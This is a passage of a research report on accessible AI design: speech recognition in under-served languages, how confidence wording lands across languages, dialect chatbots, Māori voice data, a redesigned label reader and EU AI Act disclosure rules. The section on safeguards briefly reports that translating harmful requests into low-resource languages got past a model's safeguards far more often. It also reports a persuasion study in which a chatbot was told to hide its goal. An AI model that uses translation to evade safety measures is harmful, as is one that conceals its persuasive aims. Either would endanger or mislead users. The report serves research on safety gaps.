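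Even a little training in a language can make speech recognition much more accurate in that language. In *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara* (2026), every version of Whisper had a word error rate above 100% in Bambara, while MMS, whose training included a small amount of Bambara, had a rate of 61%. *WaxalNet* (2026) further trained a version of Omnilingual ASR on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The model's character error rate averaged 9.8%, but ranged from 2.8% in Luganda to 23.5% in Ikposo.

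Test results can also overstate how well a system works. *AfriVox-v2* (2026) found that some models did better on spontaneous Swahili and Kinyarwanda than on a test made up mainly of read speech, even though people usually speak less clearly in conversation, which should make it harder to transcribe. The researchers warn that a good score may reflect a model's training data rather than how well it would handle new speakers.

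One version of Omnilingual ASR can attempt to transcribe a language it was not trained on, given a handful of recordings with transcripts. The results are less accurate than with full training, but a community can try this version without hiring engineers or renting powerful computers.

### The same words can signal different certainty

A system that speaks a language also has to convey how certain its answers are. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied this in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, and prompted the models to include a phrase expressing confidence or doubt in each answer.

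Three speakers of each language then rated GPT-4o's phrases from 1 to 7 for certainty. The researchers counted ratings of 1 or 2 as weak ("I think"), 3 to 5 as moderate ("It is most likely") and 6 or 7 as strong ("I am 100% sure it is"). They trained software on these ratings to classify the Llama models' phrases.

GPT-4o's wording broadly matched the habits linguists have documented in each language. In Japanese, 59% of its phrases were weak. Strong phrases made up 42% in English, 53% in German and 80% in Mandarin. But strong wording was not a reliable sign of accuracy. In English, 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. The share was higher in every other language, reaching 18% in Mandarin. The Llama models did much worse, and were about as accurate with weak phrases as with strong ones.

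To find out how people react to these phrases, Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. They left out Mandarin because the models produced so few weak phrases in it. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question came with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and the person chose to rely on the answer or look it up.

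The researchers multiplied the share of strongly worded answers that people relied on by the share that were wrong. The result estimates how often someone who gets a strongly worded answer will rely on a false one. For GPT-4o, the figures were:

| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on a strongly worded answer | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
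| Estimated reliance on a false answer | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The Japanese estimate is nearly 1.6 times the English one. The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English, so GPT-4o's frequent hedging in Japanese may not make people as careful as hoped.

This probably happens because listeners compare a phrase with what speakers of the language normally say. If a colleague starts every sentence with "I think", people stop hearing any doubt in it. Japanese speakers routinely soften statements, so listeners learn less from a soft phrase about how sure the speaker is. Rathi and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly, but differences between national groups can't alone explain the effect, because each person answered in both languages.

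The estimates in the bottom row are tentative because they combine two separate experiments, and nobody in the second saw GPT-4o's actual answers. They also apply only to strongly worded answers, which were a minority in Japanese. The models date from 2024. All five languages are well supported, so we can't assume that Twi or Odia speakers would react like any of these groups. But the study shows that developers can't assume a translated "I'm not sure" will have the same effect as the original.

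### Accuracy and safeguards also vary between languages

GPT-4o answered 81% of Rathi and colleagues' questions correctly in English and between 76% and 78% in the other four languages. The smallest Llama model scored 59% in English but 23% in German, no better than guessing among four options. The researchers machine-translated most of the questions, so translation errors may account for part of the gaps.

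There is often little evidence about how accurate AI is in smaller languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (2026), a study of answers in Nepali, points out that researchers have mostly evaluated health chatbots in English.

Researchers have more evidence about safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated dangerous requests from English into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. That experiment was a deliberate attack, but another study the paper cites found that harmful content was about three times as likely in these languages as in well-resourced ones even when the user had no bad intent. Someone asking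 about self-harm in their own language could therefore get a worse answer than an English speaker would.

Those experiments used older models. Developers have since built filters that cover as many as 119 languages, though the filters rely heavily on safety examples machine-translated from English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, still finds consistently weaker safeguards in under-served languages.

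*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests a reason. It found that models' internal representations of harmful requests in under-served languages were only weakly connected to the patterns learned from English safety training. This correlation doesn't prove that the weak connection causes the failures. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) adds that a model may write so poorly in some languages that testers can mistake bad grammar for unsafe behaviour. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, especially for the newest models.

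A Dagbani speaker who doubts a chatbot's answer may find little written in Dagbani to compare it with, while an English speaker can usually search the web or ask another chatbot.

### When a chatbot uses its users' dialect

Speakers of a dialect may not need a system to talk as they do. Someone who speaks only Ewe needs answers in Ewe, but most speakers of African American English can easily follow standard American English. They still benefit if a system understands their own speech, which language models often do badly.

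Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, tested whether people want AI to speak as they do. They recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, the vocabulary that many LGBTQ+ people in the US use among themselves. Each person watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI agent suggested answers in standard English for one video and in the person's own dialect or slang for the other. People could accept each suggestion or work out the answer themselves.

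Speakers of African American English accepted slightly fewer suggestions from an agent that used the dialect than from one that used standard English (d = 0.12). They also trusted the dialect agent less (d = 0.19), found it more frustrating, and clearly preferred the standard English agent (d = 0.44). The researchers had expected the familiar style to increase trust and reliance.

The results for queer slang were more mixed. People had a stronger sense of dealing with someone when the agent used slang (d = 0.23), but they also found it more frustrating. They had no overall preference and trusted the two agents about equally. The paper's abstract suggests that this group also relied more on the agent that used standard English, but the difference was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

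The main results include only people who recognised the style the agent was meant to use. The experiment also counted accepting any suggestion, right or wrong, as reliance, so it can't show whether either style led to more mistakes. But it is good evidence that people don't automatically trust a machine more because it talks like them.

People's comments help explain the results. Some enjoyed the familiarity. One person said the agent's answers "felt more like me talking", and another wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" This familiarity could feel like recognition to people who are used to software that ignores or misunderstands the way they speak.

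Others heard mockery, and one participant disliked the idea of an AI using African American English, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. A friend's use of a dialect usually reflects a shared life, but a company's chatbot has no such connection and may be copying a stereotype. Several people also thought the style was wrong for answering factual questions. A few called it improper English, which may reflect a prejudice that speakers of the dialect have faced themselves.

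The quality of the imitation probably mattered too. Basoah and colleagues generated the slang by telling GPT-4 to imitate drag performers such as RuPaul, and one participant objected that even people who use the slang "don't talk like that constantly". The researchers had other people check that the phrases fit the style, but even authentic phrases can become tiresome when every answer contains one.

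People may welcome a chatbot with their accent more than one that uses their slang. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better than standard ones, even among people who speak it, but participants preferred a chatbot with an African American voice in spoken conversations. The participants were judging other people's conversations, so they might react differently if they used the chatbot themselves.

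### Māori control over recordings and voices

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, built its own speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) describes how Te Hiku asked people to record themselves reading sentences. In ten days, about 2,500 people contributed 310 hours of speech. The speakers kept ownership of their recordings, which Te Hiku promised to look after as a guardian.

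That promise probably helped a great deal. Caleb Moses, a data scientist on the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have collected so much. The broadcaster also had about 1,000 hours of archive recordings spanning more than 30 years, according to The Spinoff. The system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English, according to an IEEE Spectrum article by Laurie Winkless that Telkom University (2026) reposted.

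Te Hiku releases its tools under a licence that is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and forbids uses such as discrimination. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships, so that Māori keep control of the data.

Who controls the technology also affects its quality. Scoop reports that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, blames bad pronunciation in Google's and OpenAI's tools on a lack of proficient Māori speakers among their makers. Dialects also differ. Some Māori say *tupuna* for "ancestor" and others say *tipuna*, so a single standard voice would be wrong for many listeners. Te Taka Keegan, a computer scientist at the University of Waikato, told 1News in *'What is real?'* (2025) that "voices are identity".

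Keegan's team made a synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect by recording a respected local authority on the language speaking thousands of sentences. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes the voice as hard to tell from hers. The team decided not to release it publicly, and Keegan is discussing guardianship with the three iwi (tribes) to which the speaker has ties.

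This caution makes sense because of trust as well as ownership. If anyone could use the voice, someone could make it give wrong medical advice or promote a product, and listeners might believe it because they respect the woman it copies. The people who know her are also well placed to judge which uses she would accept.

If every group restricted access to its tools, smaller communities would have less to build on. Meta released Omnilingual ASR openly so that any community could adapt it, and Te Hiku itself began with an open-source model from the Mozilla Foundation. Running a voice also costs money, and Keegan's team depends on a local company that donated a year of hosting and computing power. A reasonable compromise may be to share general recognition software widely but let the community decide who can use a recognisable person's voice.

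## Which design choices keep the access and reduce misplaced trust?

The most useful design choices are probably those that help people catch errors. Designers can usually stop a tool from claiming to have feelings or a personal life without making it harder to use, but that won't stop someone from believing the tool when it misreads a dose. In one experiment, blind users found many more unreliable statements when they could compare several AI descriptions of the same image. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" also made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong answers. Just telling people that they're talking to an AI seems to help much less, at least if they already know. Most of these measures take up users' time, and researchers have tested few of them with disabled people.

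### Choosing cues one at a time

Freire and colleagues propose that a human-like cue shouldn't imply more than the system needs to do its job. In an app that reads medicine labels, speech passes this test because the user may not be able to read a screen. A message like "I've missed you!" fails because it implies a relationship that has nothing to do with reading labels.

Xiao and colleagues say designers should adjust how human-like a system is to match what it can do, what people use it for and what users' culture leads them to expect. A friendly avatar might suit a children's learning app, while a financial service might need a more serious style. Their paper is theoretical and includes no user study. Freire and colleagues drew their principle from a literature review, and they accept that particular measures still need testing.

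Both teams warn against cues that suggest abilities a system lacks, and both want more caution where mistakes or emotional attachment could do serious harm. They differ mainly over how human-like a capable system may be. Suppose an app that reads labels improves from 80% to 99% accuracy. Under Xiao and colleagues' approach, the company could justify a more expressive persona because the app's ability now matches it. Under Freire and colleagues' principle, the company would still need a reason for the persona, and it is hard to see what a persona would add to reading a label.

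Freire and colleagues' principle seems a better starting point for access tools, because one tool can be good at some tasks and bad at others. The app in the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues described scenes well but often misread text, so no single level of human-likeness would have matched its competence. New users also know least about a tool's mistakes, which is a concern for Xiao and colleagues' suggestion that human-likeness might need to start high to get people engaged.

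Removing human-like cues can also reduce access. Freire and colleagues suggest voices that don't perfectly reproduce human intonation, so that listeners remember they're hearing a machine. But some people with hearing loss find human-sounding voices easier to understand. A short tone before each answer could identify the machine without making the words less clear.

### Showing where descriptions disagree

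Many ways of showing a model's uncertainty, such as heatmaps that colour parts of an image, depend on sight. The clay-modelling study by Kim and colleagues cites earlier work on an alternative that uses touch. In that work, blind people explored images layer by layer and became more sceptical of AI errors than when they read captions.

Meng Chen, Akhil Iyer and Amy Pavel tested another approach with 15 screen reader users in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. Nine participants were totally blind and six had some light perception. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote three descriptions of every image. Participants got a single description for three images, a list of all nine for another three, and a combined version for the rest. The combined version merged the descriptions into one text, with wording such as "a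 marble or glass or wood top", and summarised where the models agreed and disagreed.

Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, which could mean false, speculative or a matter of opinion. The first three rows of the table give totals for all participants:

| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
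| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average flags per image, of any kind | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description. That figure includes false alarms and opinions, but the number of false and speculative claims that people correctly flagged rose by a similar factor, from 18 to 91. False alarms also increased but made up a smaller share of the flags, which suggests that participants weren't just becoming suspicious of everything.

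The effect would probably be smaller in daily life. Nine descriptions contain more errors than one, so participants had more to find. The researchers also asked them to look for problems and chose difficult or ambiguous images. When the image is a clear photo of a cereal box, trusting the description less might be a mistake.

The extra information also takes time to hear. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the full list of descriptions was too much, because a screen reader reads text in order and they had to remember what each description contained. Eleven liked the summary of agreements and disagreements best. This approach would be harder to use with live video, where there may be no time to read out the alternatives.

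One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and said he could check by holding it. If a model got the shape wrong, he would be more sceptical of the rest of its description.

### Why agreement isn't proof

Another participant felt "pretty secure" about statements that all the models agreed on. Agreement makes an answer somewhat more likely to be right, particularly if the models come from different companies. But models given the same photo can make the same mistake. If glare hides the "1" in "15 mg", three models may all read "5 mg". Models trained on similar material may also fill a gap with the same common dose.

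If glare obscures a medicine label in a photo, a second photo from another angle may avoid the glare, and a pharmacist's record doesn't depend on the photo at all. When the app has only reread the same photo, a designer should therefore prefer "three readings of this photo gave 5 milligrams" to "confirmed: 5 milligrams", so that the user knows what the app has checked.

Differences between models' responses can also mislead people. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the responses. A summary should distinguish contradictions between responses from details that only some of them include.

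### Saying "I'm not sure"

A simpler design is for the system to say when it is unsure. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people in the US, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. In one group, some answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". In another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

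| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | Not shown the AI's answer |
| Answered correctly overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges helped people avoid some of the AI's mistakes without making them less accurate overall on the questions it got right. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But people who saw hedges still did much worse than people who had no AI on the questions the AI got wrong, so hedging did not eliminate overreliance.

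First-person hedges such as "I'm not sure" are a human-like cue, but they didn't make people rate the system as more human-like. They made people less keen to use it, which could discourage companies from adding them.

In that experiment, the hedges appeared at random, whether or not the answer was right, so the results show only how people react to the words. In a real product, the benefit depends on whether the hedges appear on the answers most likely to be wrong. Freire and colleagues warn that a model's expressions of confidence aren't a calibrated estimate of its accuracy. An app would do better to base its warnings on something it can measure, such as blur in the photo or disagreement between readings.

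Hedging some answers might also make the unhedged ones seem certain. One participant in Chen, Iyer and Pavel's study judged a chart description with factual errors reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps". But in the medical experiment, when an answer was wrong and unhedged, people who saw hedges on other answers did no worse than people who never saw a hedge.

More detailed warnings aren't necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more but didn't make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relationships stated in an answer made people check outside sources less. People may take detailed markings as a sign that someone has already checked the answer.

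A hedge also helps only if the user can act on it. The people answering medical questions could open links or search the web, but a blind person alone with a bottle needs to know which part of the answer is doubtful and how to check it. "I'm not sure about the last digit. Turning the bottle away from the light may help" is much more useful than a general warning that AI can make mistakes.

### Declining to answer and helping with the next photo

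Sometimes an app should decline to answer. Declining protects people from guesses, but it also denies them information that some may have no other way to get. One of the diary study's participants wanted best-effort estimates with caveats on subjects where the app gave him no information.

A designer can set the confidence level an app needs before answering by comparing the value of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the user, a wrong answer −*c* points and declining 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

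When a user asks about the colour of a shirt, a wrong answer might do about as much harm as a right one does good. Then *c* is 1, and the app should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. For a dose of medicine, a wrong answer might do 49 times as much harm as a right one does good, so the app should answer only if it is more than 98% likely to be right. If the user has nobody else to ask, declining also does harm, so the threshold should be somewhat lower. Applying these thresholds requires a reasonable estimate of *p*, the probability that the answer is right, which is often difficult to get.

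Current models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found in autumn 2026 that leading models guessed on between 4% and 59% of the factual questions they couldn't answer correctly. The test didn't use images, so it doesn't show which model would decline to read a blurred label. A low guessing rate also isn't enough by itself, because a model could achieve it by declining every question.

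When an app declines a request because the photo is poor, it should help the user take a better one. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recommend instructions that don't depend on sight, such as turning a can slowly clockwise until a sound plays. Two participants wanted the app to tell them when a receipt was upside down and how to fix it, for instance by keeping the phone still and turning the receipt. Another wanted it to keep giving directions until the thing he cared about was centred in the picture.

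These recommendations came from the participants' experiences and earlier work, and the researchers didn't test them. Spoken guidance could be tiring if each correction takes several attempts, and someone with a tremor may not be able to follow it. After a couple of failed photos, the app should therefore offer other options, such as a barcode scan or a call to a person.

### Making a notice that people can perceive

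A written notice may never reach someone who is using the product by voice, so the best way to deliver it depends on the person:

- By ear. A short spoken sentence can introduce the system, and the user should be able to ask "Am I talking to a machine?" at any time and get a true answer. A tone can mark later turns without repeating the sentence.
- In braille. A refreshable braille display raises and lowers small pins to form text. The notice has to be real text rather than a picture of text, and short enough to read quickly. A tone or a change of voice won't help someone who is both deaf and blind.
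- In sign. A deaf person may prefer a short clip in their own sign language, which deaf reviewers can check in advance. A signing avatar should sign that it is computer-generated.
- In plain language. "This is a computer program. It is not a person. It can be wrong" is clearer than "This experience uses generative AI". People with intellectual disabilities should help test the wording.

If AI handles a language badly, a native speaker could record the notice once, so that it doesn't depend on a doubtful translation. Users should be able to find all these notices again after the conversation starts.

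For someone with memory problems, it makes sense to repeat the notice after a long break, when they seem to think they're talking to a human, and before they act on anything important. The right interval probably varies from person to person, and no trial seems to have compared intervals for people with dementia.

The wording of reminders that a chatbot isn't human also matters. *Remini* (2025) describes a chatbot that helps people who are close to each other reminisce in a group chat. Its playful reminders that it isn't human include "I have been enjoying wandering my virtual garden!" Many people would take this as a joke, but its literal meaning is that the chatbot has a garden and enjoys walking in it. "I am a computer program" would be much safer for someone who is already confused.

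### Do reminders help?

A notice may change very little for people who already know they're using AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent label, before and during the chat, saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, which set out what it should argue for, how it should persuade people and that it should hide this goal.

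Without a notice, people's support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, although nearly 98% of that group remembered the label. With both the label and the instructions, it rose by only 6.3 points. The label alone probably failed because it added no new information. In the group without a label, at least 98% of people knew they had been talking to an AI.

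This study measured political persuasion, not belief in a misread label, and its participants didn't need the chatbot. The effect of showing the instructions might also fade as people get used to them. Still, the result suggests that a notice should contain something people don't already know. Most users of a label reader know that it is a machine, but they may not know that it reads flat boxes better than round bottles. Users of a companion chatbot might learn more from "this app's maker earns money when you keep talking" than from another reminder that the chatbot isn't human.

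Reminding people that a chatbot isn't human could even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who point out that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is. Some confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could therefore strengthen the attachment it was meant to weaken. It could also make an isolated person feel more alone, and the researchers warn that in extreme cases it might contribute to suicidal thoughts.

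These are reasonable worries, but the paper isn't a trial and doesn't show how often reminders cause harm. Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

The argument against reminding people that a chatbot isn't human applies mainly to those who knowingly choose one. Someone with dementia who is about to travel to meet a chatbot believes it is a person, and a reminder might correct that. An app should therefore remind people clearly if the problem is confusion, but if the problem is dependence, it would probably be better to stop the chatbot from pleading with people to stay. The app should tell the truth whenever someone asks, but it needn't interrupt a person in distress just because three hours have passed.

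### Control over the conversation

People need different things from the same tool, so they should control some of its settings. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suggest that an app ask early whether someone prefers one sentence or several, and let them change how it behaves for different tasks. Useful settings include the voice and its speed, how much detail the app gives, how warm it sounds, and how long it waits before assuming the user has finished speaking.

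CANAXESS points out that someone may speak fluently at home but pause much more in public or under pressure, so a single fixed pause length may not suit even one person. People should also be able to start a request by speaking, type a difficult word and then continue by voice without losing anything. If speech recognition fails, asking the person to "say that again" may only repeat the failure. CANAXESS is a consultancy and gives no trial results for this guidance, but it would be fairly easy to test.

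A warmth setting is riskier, because training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. Developers might reduce this risk by having the model produce the facts in a neutral style first, then letting the setting change only the greeting and other words around them. The name and dose of a medicine, for example, would stay the same. Developers would still have to check whether users believed wrong answers more often in the warmer version.

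Settings might also remind people that they are talking to a machine. Freire and colleagues describe Jonathan Birch's suggestion that a chatbot regularly invite users to change its personality, which would make it obvious that someone had constructed that personality. But in the slider study by Jayasiriwardene and colleagues, people found the adjustable chatbot more human-like, so designers shouldn't assume that a settings menu will make a chatbot seem less so.

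Many people never change a setting, and some can't without help. The defaults should therefore be safe for a new user, and every setting should work by voice, keyboard and touch.

The app should also let users contact a person, such as a pharmacist or a sighted volunteer. If the user agrees, it can pass on the photo and the question so that the user doesn't have to start again. Some users chose the app for privacy, so contacting a person should be optional.

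### Redesigning a medication-label reader

Imagine a label reader with a cheerful persona called Mia. A blind man photographs a round bottle, and glare hides one digit of the strength. The app replies, "All sorted! These are your 5 mg tablets. Take two a day." The bottle actually contains 15 mg tablets. A redesigned version could work like this:

1. The app introduces itself in the voice and at the speed he has chosen: "Automatic label reader. It sometimes misreads doses, especially on round bottles." It has no name and makes no small talk. The same words appear on his braille display, if he uses one.
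2. Before reading the label, the app checks the picture for blur, glare and missing edges. It tells him, "Light is covering part of the label. Turn the bottle slowly to the left until you hear a tone."
3. The app takes several pictures as the bottle turns. Two models from different companies separately copy out the medicine's name, its strength and the directions. If there is a barcode, the app looks that up as well.
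4. If the readings match, the app reads out the label's exact words. If they don't, it tells him which part is in doubt: "I can't confirm the strength. One reading was 5 milligrams and the other was 15."
5. If he asks, "Isn't it 5?", the app reads the label again without passing his suggestion to the models, so that they can't simply agree with him.
6. If the strength is still unclear, the app declines to choose. It offers to take another picture, or to call his pharmacist and send the photo.

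The app keeps speech and follow-up questions, which he needs, and drops Mia, whom he probably doesn't need. The warnings still use "I" because it is short and familiar, and there is little evidence that it does harm.

The redesign is slower, and running two models is more expensive. The photo may also go to two companies instead of one, and many disabled people object to sharing sensitive images with technology companies. The developer could reduce this problem by running one of the models on the phone or by requiring both companies to delete the photo. The app shouldn't refuse to read a label because the user's name is on it.

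A person with memory problems might ask, "Have I taken these pills today?" A photo of the label doesn't show that, so the app should say it can't tell and suggest checking a pill organiser or calling someone. A friendly guess could lead to a missed or double dose.

### Testing it on errors as well as satisfaction

Disabled people should help decide what to test, including which mistakes count as serious. The participants should include both beginners and experienced users, and people who use braille, have limited control of their hands or have memory problems. They could handle real bottles filled with dummy tablets and tell the researchers what they would take.

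If an app misreads only 2% of labels, 40 people reading ten labels each would encounter about eight mistakes in total. That is too few to compare two designs, so the researchers would need to add plausible wrong readings. They should warn participants beforehand that the app can be wrong, as a real app should, and explain the added errors afterwards.

Comparing only the original and the redesign would show whether the redesign works as a whole, but not which change matters. A third version could remove only Mia's name and cheerful manner from the original. If people accepted just as many wrong doses from that version, the persona probably wasn't the cause.

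The researchers should count at least the wrong readings people accept, the right readings they reject, the labels they never manage to read, and the time people spend. Suppose each version gives 90 right readings and 10 wrong ones. People accept 88 right and 8 wrong readings with the original, and 80 right and 2 wrong with the redesign. With the redesign, they would take six fewer wrong doses but make eight more unnecessary calls to a pharmacist. Satisfaction might well fall, because people notice the calls and may never learn about the mistakes they avoided.

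User satisfaction still matters, since people may abandon an irritating app for one with weaker safeguards. Freire and colleagues recommend testing usability along with whether people's trust matches the system's reliability and whether they can stop using it. Researchers should repeat the test after people have used the system at home for several weeks, when some will have stopped checking the answers.

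## What do disclosure and accessibility laws require?

Since August 2026, companies that offer chatbots to the public in the European Union have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The notice generally has to be accessible to disabled people too. In the United States, the rules vary by state and mostly concern companion chatbots. Some states require a notice every time, but others require one only if a "reasonable person" would take the chatbot for a human, which may not help someone with dementia. None of these notices has to include a warning when an answer is likely to be wrong, so a tool that reads medicine labels can comply by announcing that it is an AI, even if it then misreads the dose.

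### The EU's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI. Providers are companies and other bodies that put an AI system on the market or into service under their own name. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, came into force a few days earlier, on 27 July. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it postponed obligations for high-risk AI systems but not the duty to tell people about AI. The only extra time it gave under Article 50 was for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

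The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably rely on them. Under the guidelines, a notice must state explicitly that the user is dealing with something artificial. It isn't enough to call the product an "assistant", to mention AI in the terms and conditions, or to add a watermark that only software can detect.

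A voice system should begin with a spoken statement such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Tones may help visually impaired people recognise the system, but they can't replace the statement. By this standard, the redesigned label reader in the previous section should probably introduce itself as an "AI label reader", because "automatic" could also describe many machines without AI.

The duty covers only some of the tools that disabled people use:

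| Tool | Must the provider tell the user it is AI? |
|---|---|
| Chatbot or voice assistant | Yes |
| Visual description tool that answers questions | Probably |
| AI robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal | Yes |
| Software that completes an AAC user's words | No |
| Automatic captions or translation | No |

The guidelines don't mention visual description tools, but they count a single question and answer as an interaction, so a tool that takes follow-up questions should qualify. They class captioning software as processing speech without holding a conversation, so Article 50(1) gives a deaf person reading captions no right to know that a machine wrote them.

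A provider doesn't have to give a notice if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission wants regulators to read this exception narrowly. The provider has to imagine an average member of the system's likely audience, and must expect less of that person if the audience includes children, older people or disabled people. If the public can use the system and some vulnerable users might not realise that it is AI, the provider can't rely on the exception at all, so in practice almost every consumer chatbot needs a notice.

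One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The guidelines say reminders are likely to be needed in riskier situations, including health advice, AI companions, and conversations with older people, disabled people or people with lower literacy. A system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or the conversation suggests they are confused about it.

The last of these requirements is the most useful because it responds to what a particular person seems to believe. The reminder rule is less well targeted. A blind programmer who uses a description tool forty times a day doesn't need repeated reminders that it is an AI, and there is only weak evidence that reminders help people who already know. The guidelines also call for proportionate notices that don't disrupt use, so a provider could reasonably let him turn off most of the reminders.

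Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### A screen reader user meets a visual label

Suppose a blind woman visits an online shop whose chat window has a badge reading "AI". The badge is an image with no text description, so her screen reader skips it. Has the company told her that she is dealing with AI?

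Article 50(5) requires notices to be clear and distinguishable, and to meet "the applicable accessibility requirements". The European Commission says that Article 50 doesn't create any accessibility requirements of its own, so a company has to check whether another law covers its product. The two main ones are:

- The Web Accessibility Directive of 2016, which covers the websites and mobile apps of public bodies.
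- The European Accessibility Act of 2019, which has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers a list of products and services, including computers, smartphones, consumer banking, e-books and online shopping. Very small companies that provide services are exempt.

The shop's chat window is part of an online shopping service, so unless the shop is very small, the badge has to work with her screen reader. A chatbot on a council's website would fall under the older directive. It's less clear whether the European Accessibility Act covers a free companion app, because chatting with a companion isn't on the Act's list of services.

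But the guidelines also say that a notice is clear only if it is noticeable and accessible for the person concerned, including a disabled person. She could therefore argue that a badge she can't perceive isn't a clear notice, even if neither directive covers the app. This seems the better reading, since the duty is meant to inform people and the badge hasn't informed her. However, it is hard to reconcile with the statement that Article 50 adds no accessibility requirements, and a court may have to decide.

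Different rules apply if she comes across a deepfake, which the Act defines as AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. Article 50(4) requires the deployer, the person or organisation using the AI system, to label the deepfake. Deployers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-Generated Content*.

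Signatories promise to make their labels detectable by assistive technology and to add audio descriptions or other cues to visual labels. For audio, they promise cues that deaf people can feel, such as a vibration before the recording plays. These promises apply "in accordance with" the two accessibility directives, so it is again unclear how much they add where neither directive applies.

Under the code, the label should also be part of the picture or video itself, so that it stays when people share it. This helps sighted people, but a screen reader can't read letters that are only pixels. The deployer therefore needs to put the same information in the image's text description, which can easily be lost when someone takes a screenshot. A blind person may then get a copy without a label their screen reader can read, even though the label is still visible in the picture.

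A blind person may also not know who wrote the text description of a picture. The guidelines exclude very short outputs from the duty to mark AI-generated content, and they give image captions and alt text (the descriptions that screen readers read out) as examples. A practical reason is that current techniques can't reliably hide a watermark in text shorter than about 200 tokens (word fragments). But the description may be her only access to the picture. If an AI wrote it and nobody checked it, a note saying so would help her decide how far to trust it, and the note wouldn't need a watermark.

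AI translations don't need a machine-readable mark either. A deployer may have to label a translation it publishes to inform the public, unless a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This matters to speakers of under-served languages because AI translations for them are more likely to contain mistakes.

### An AAC user speaks with a cloned voice

Suppose Maria lost her speech to ALS, and her communication device now speaks in a clone of her old voice. Two EU duties could affect her.

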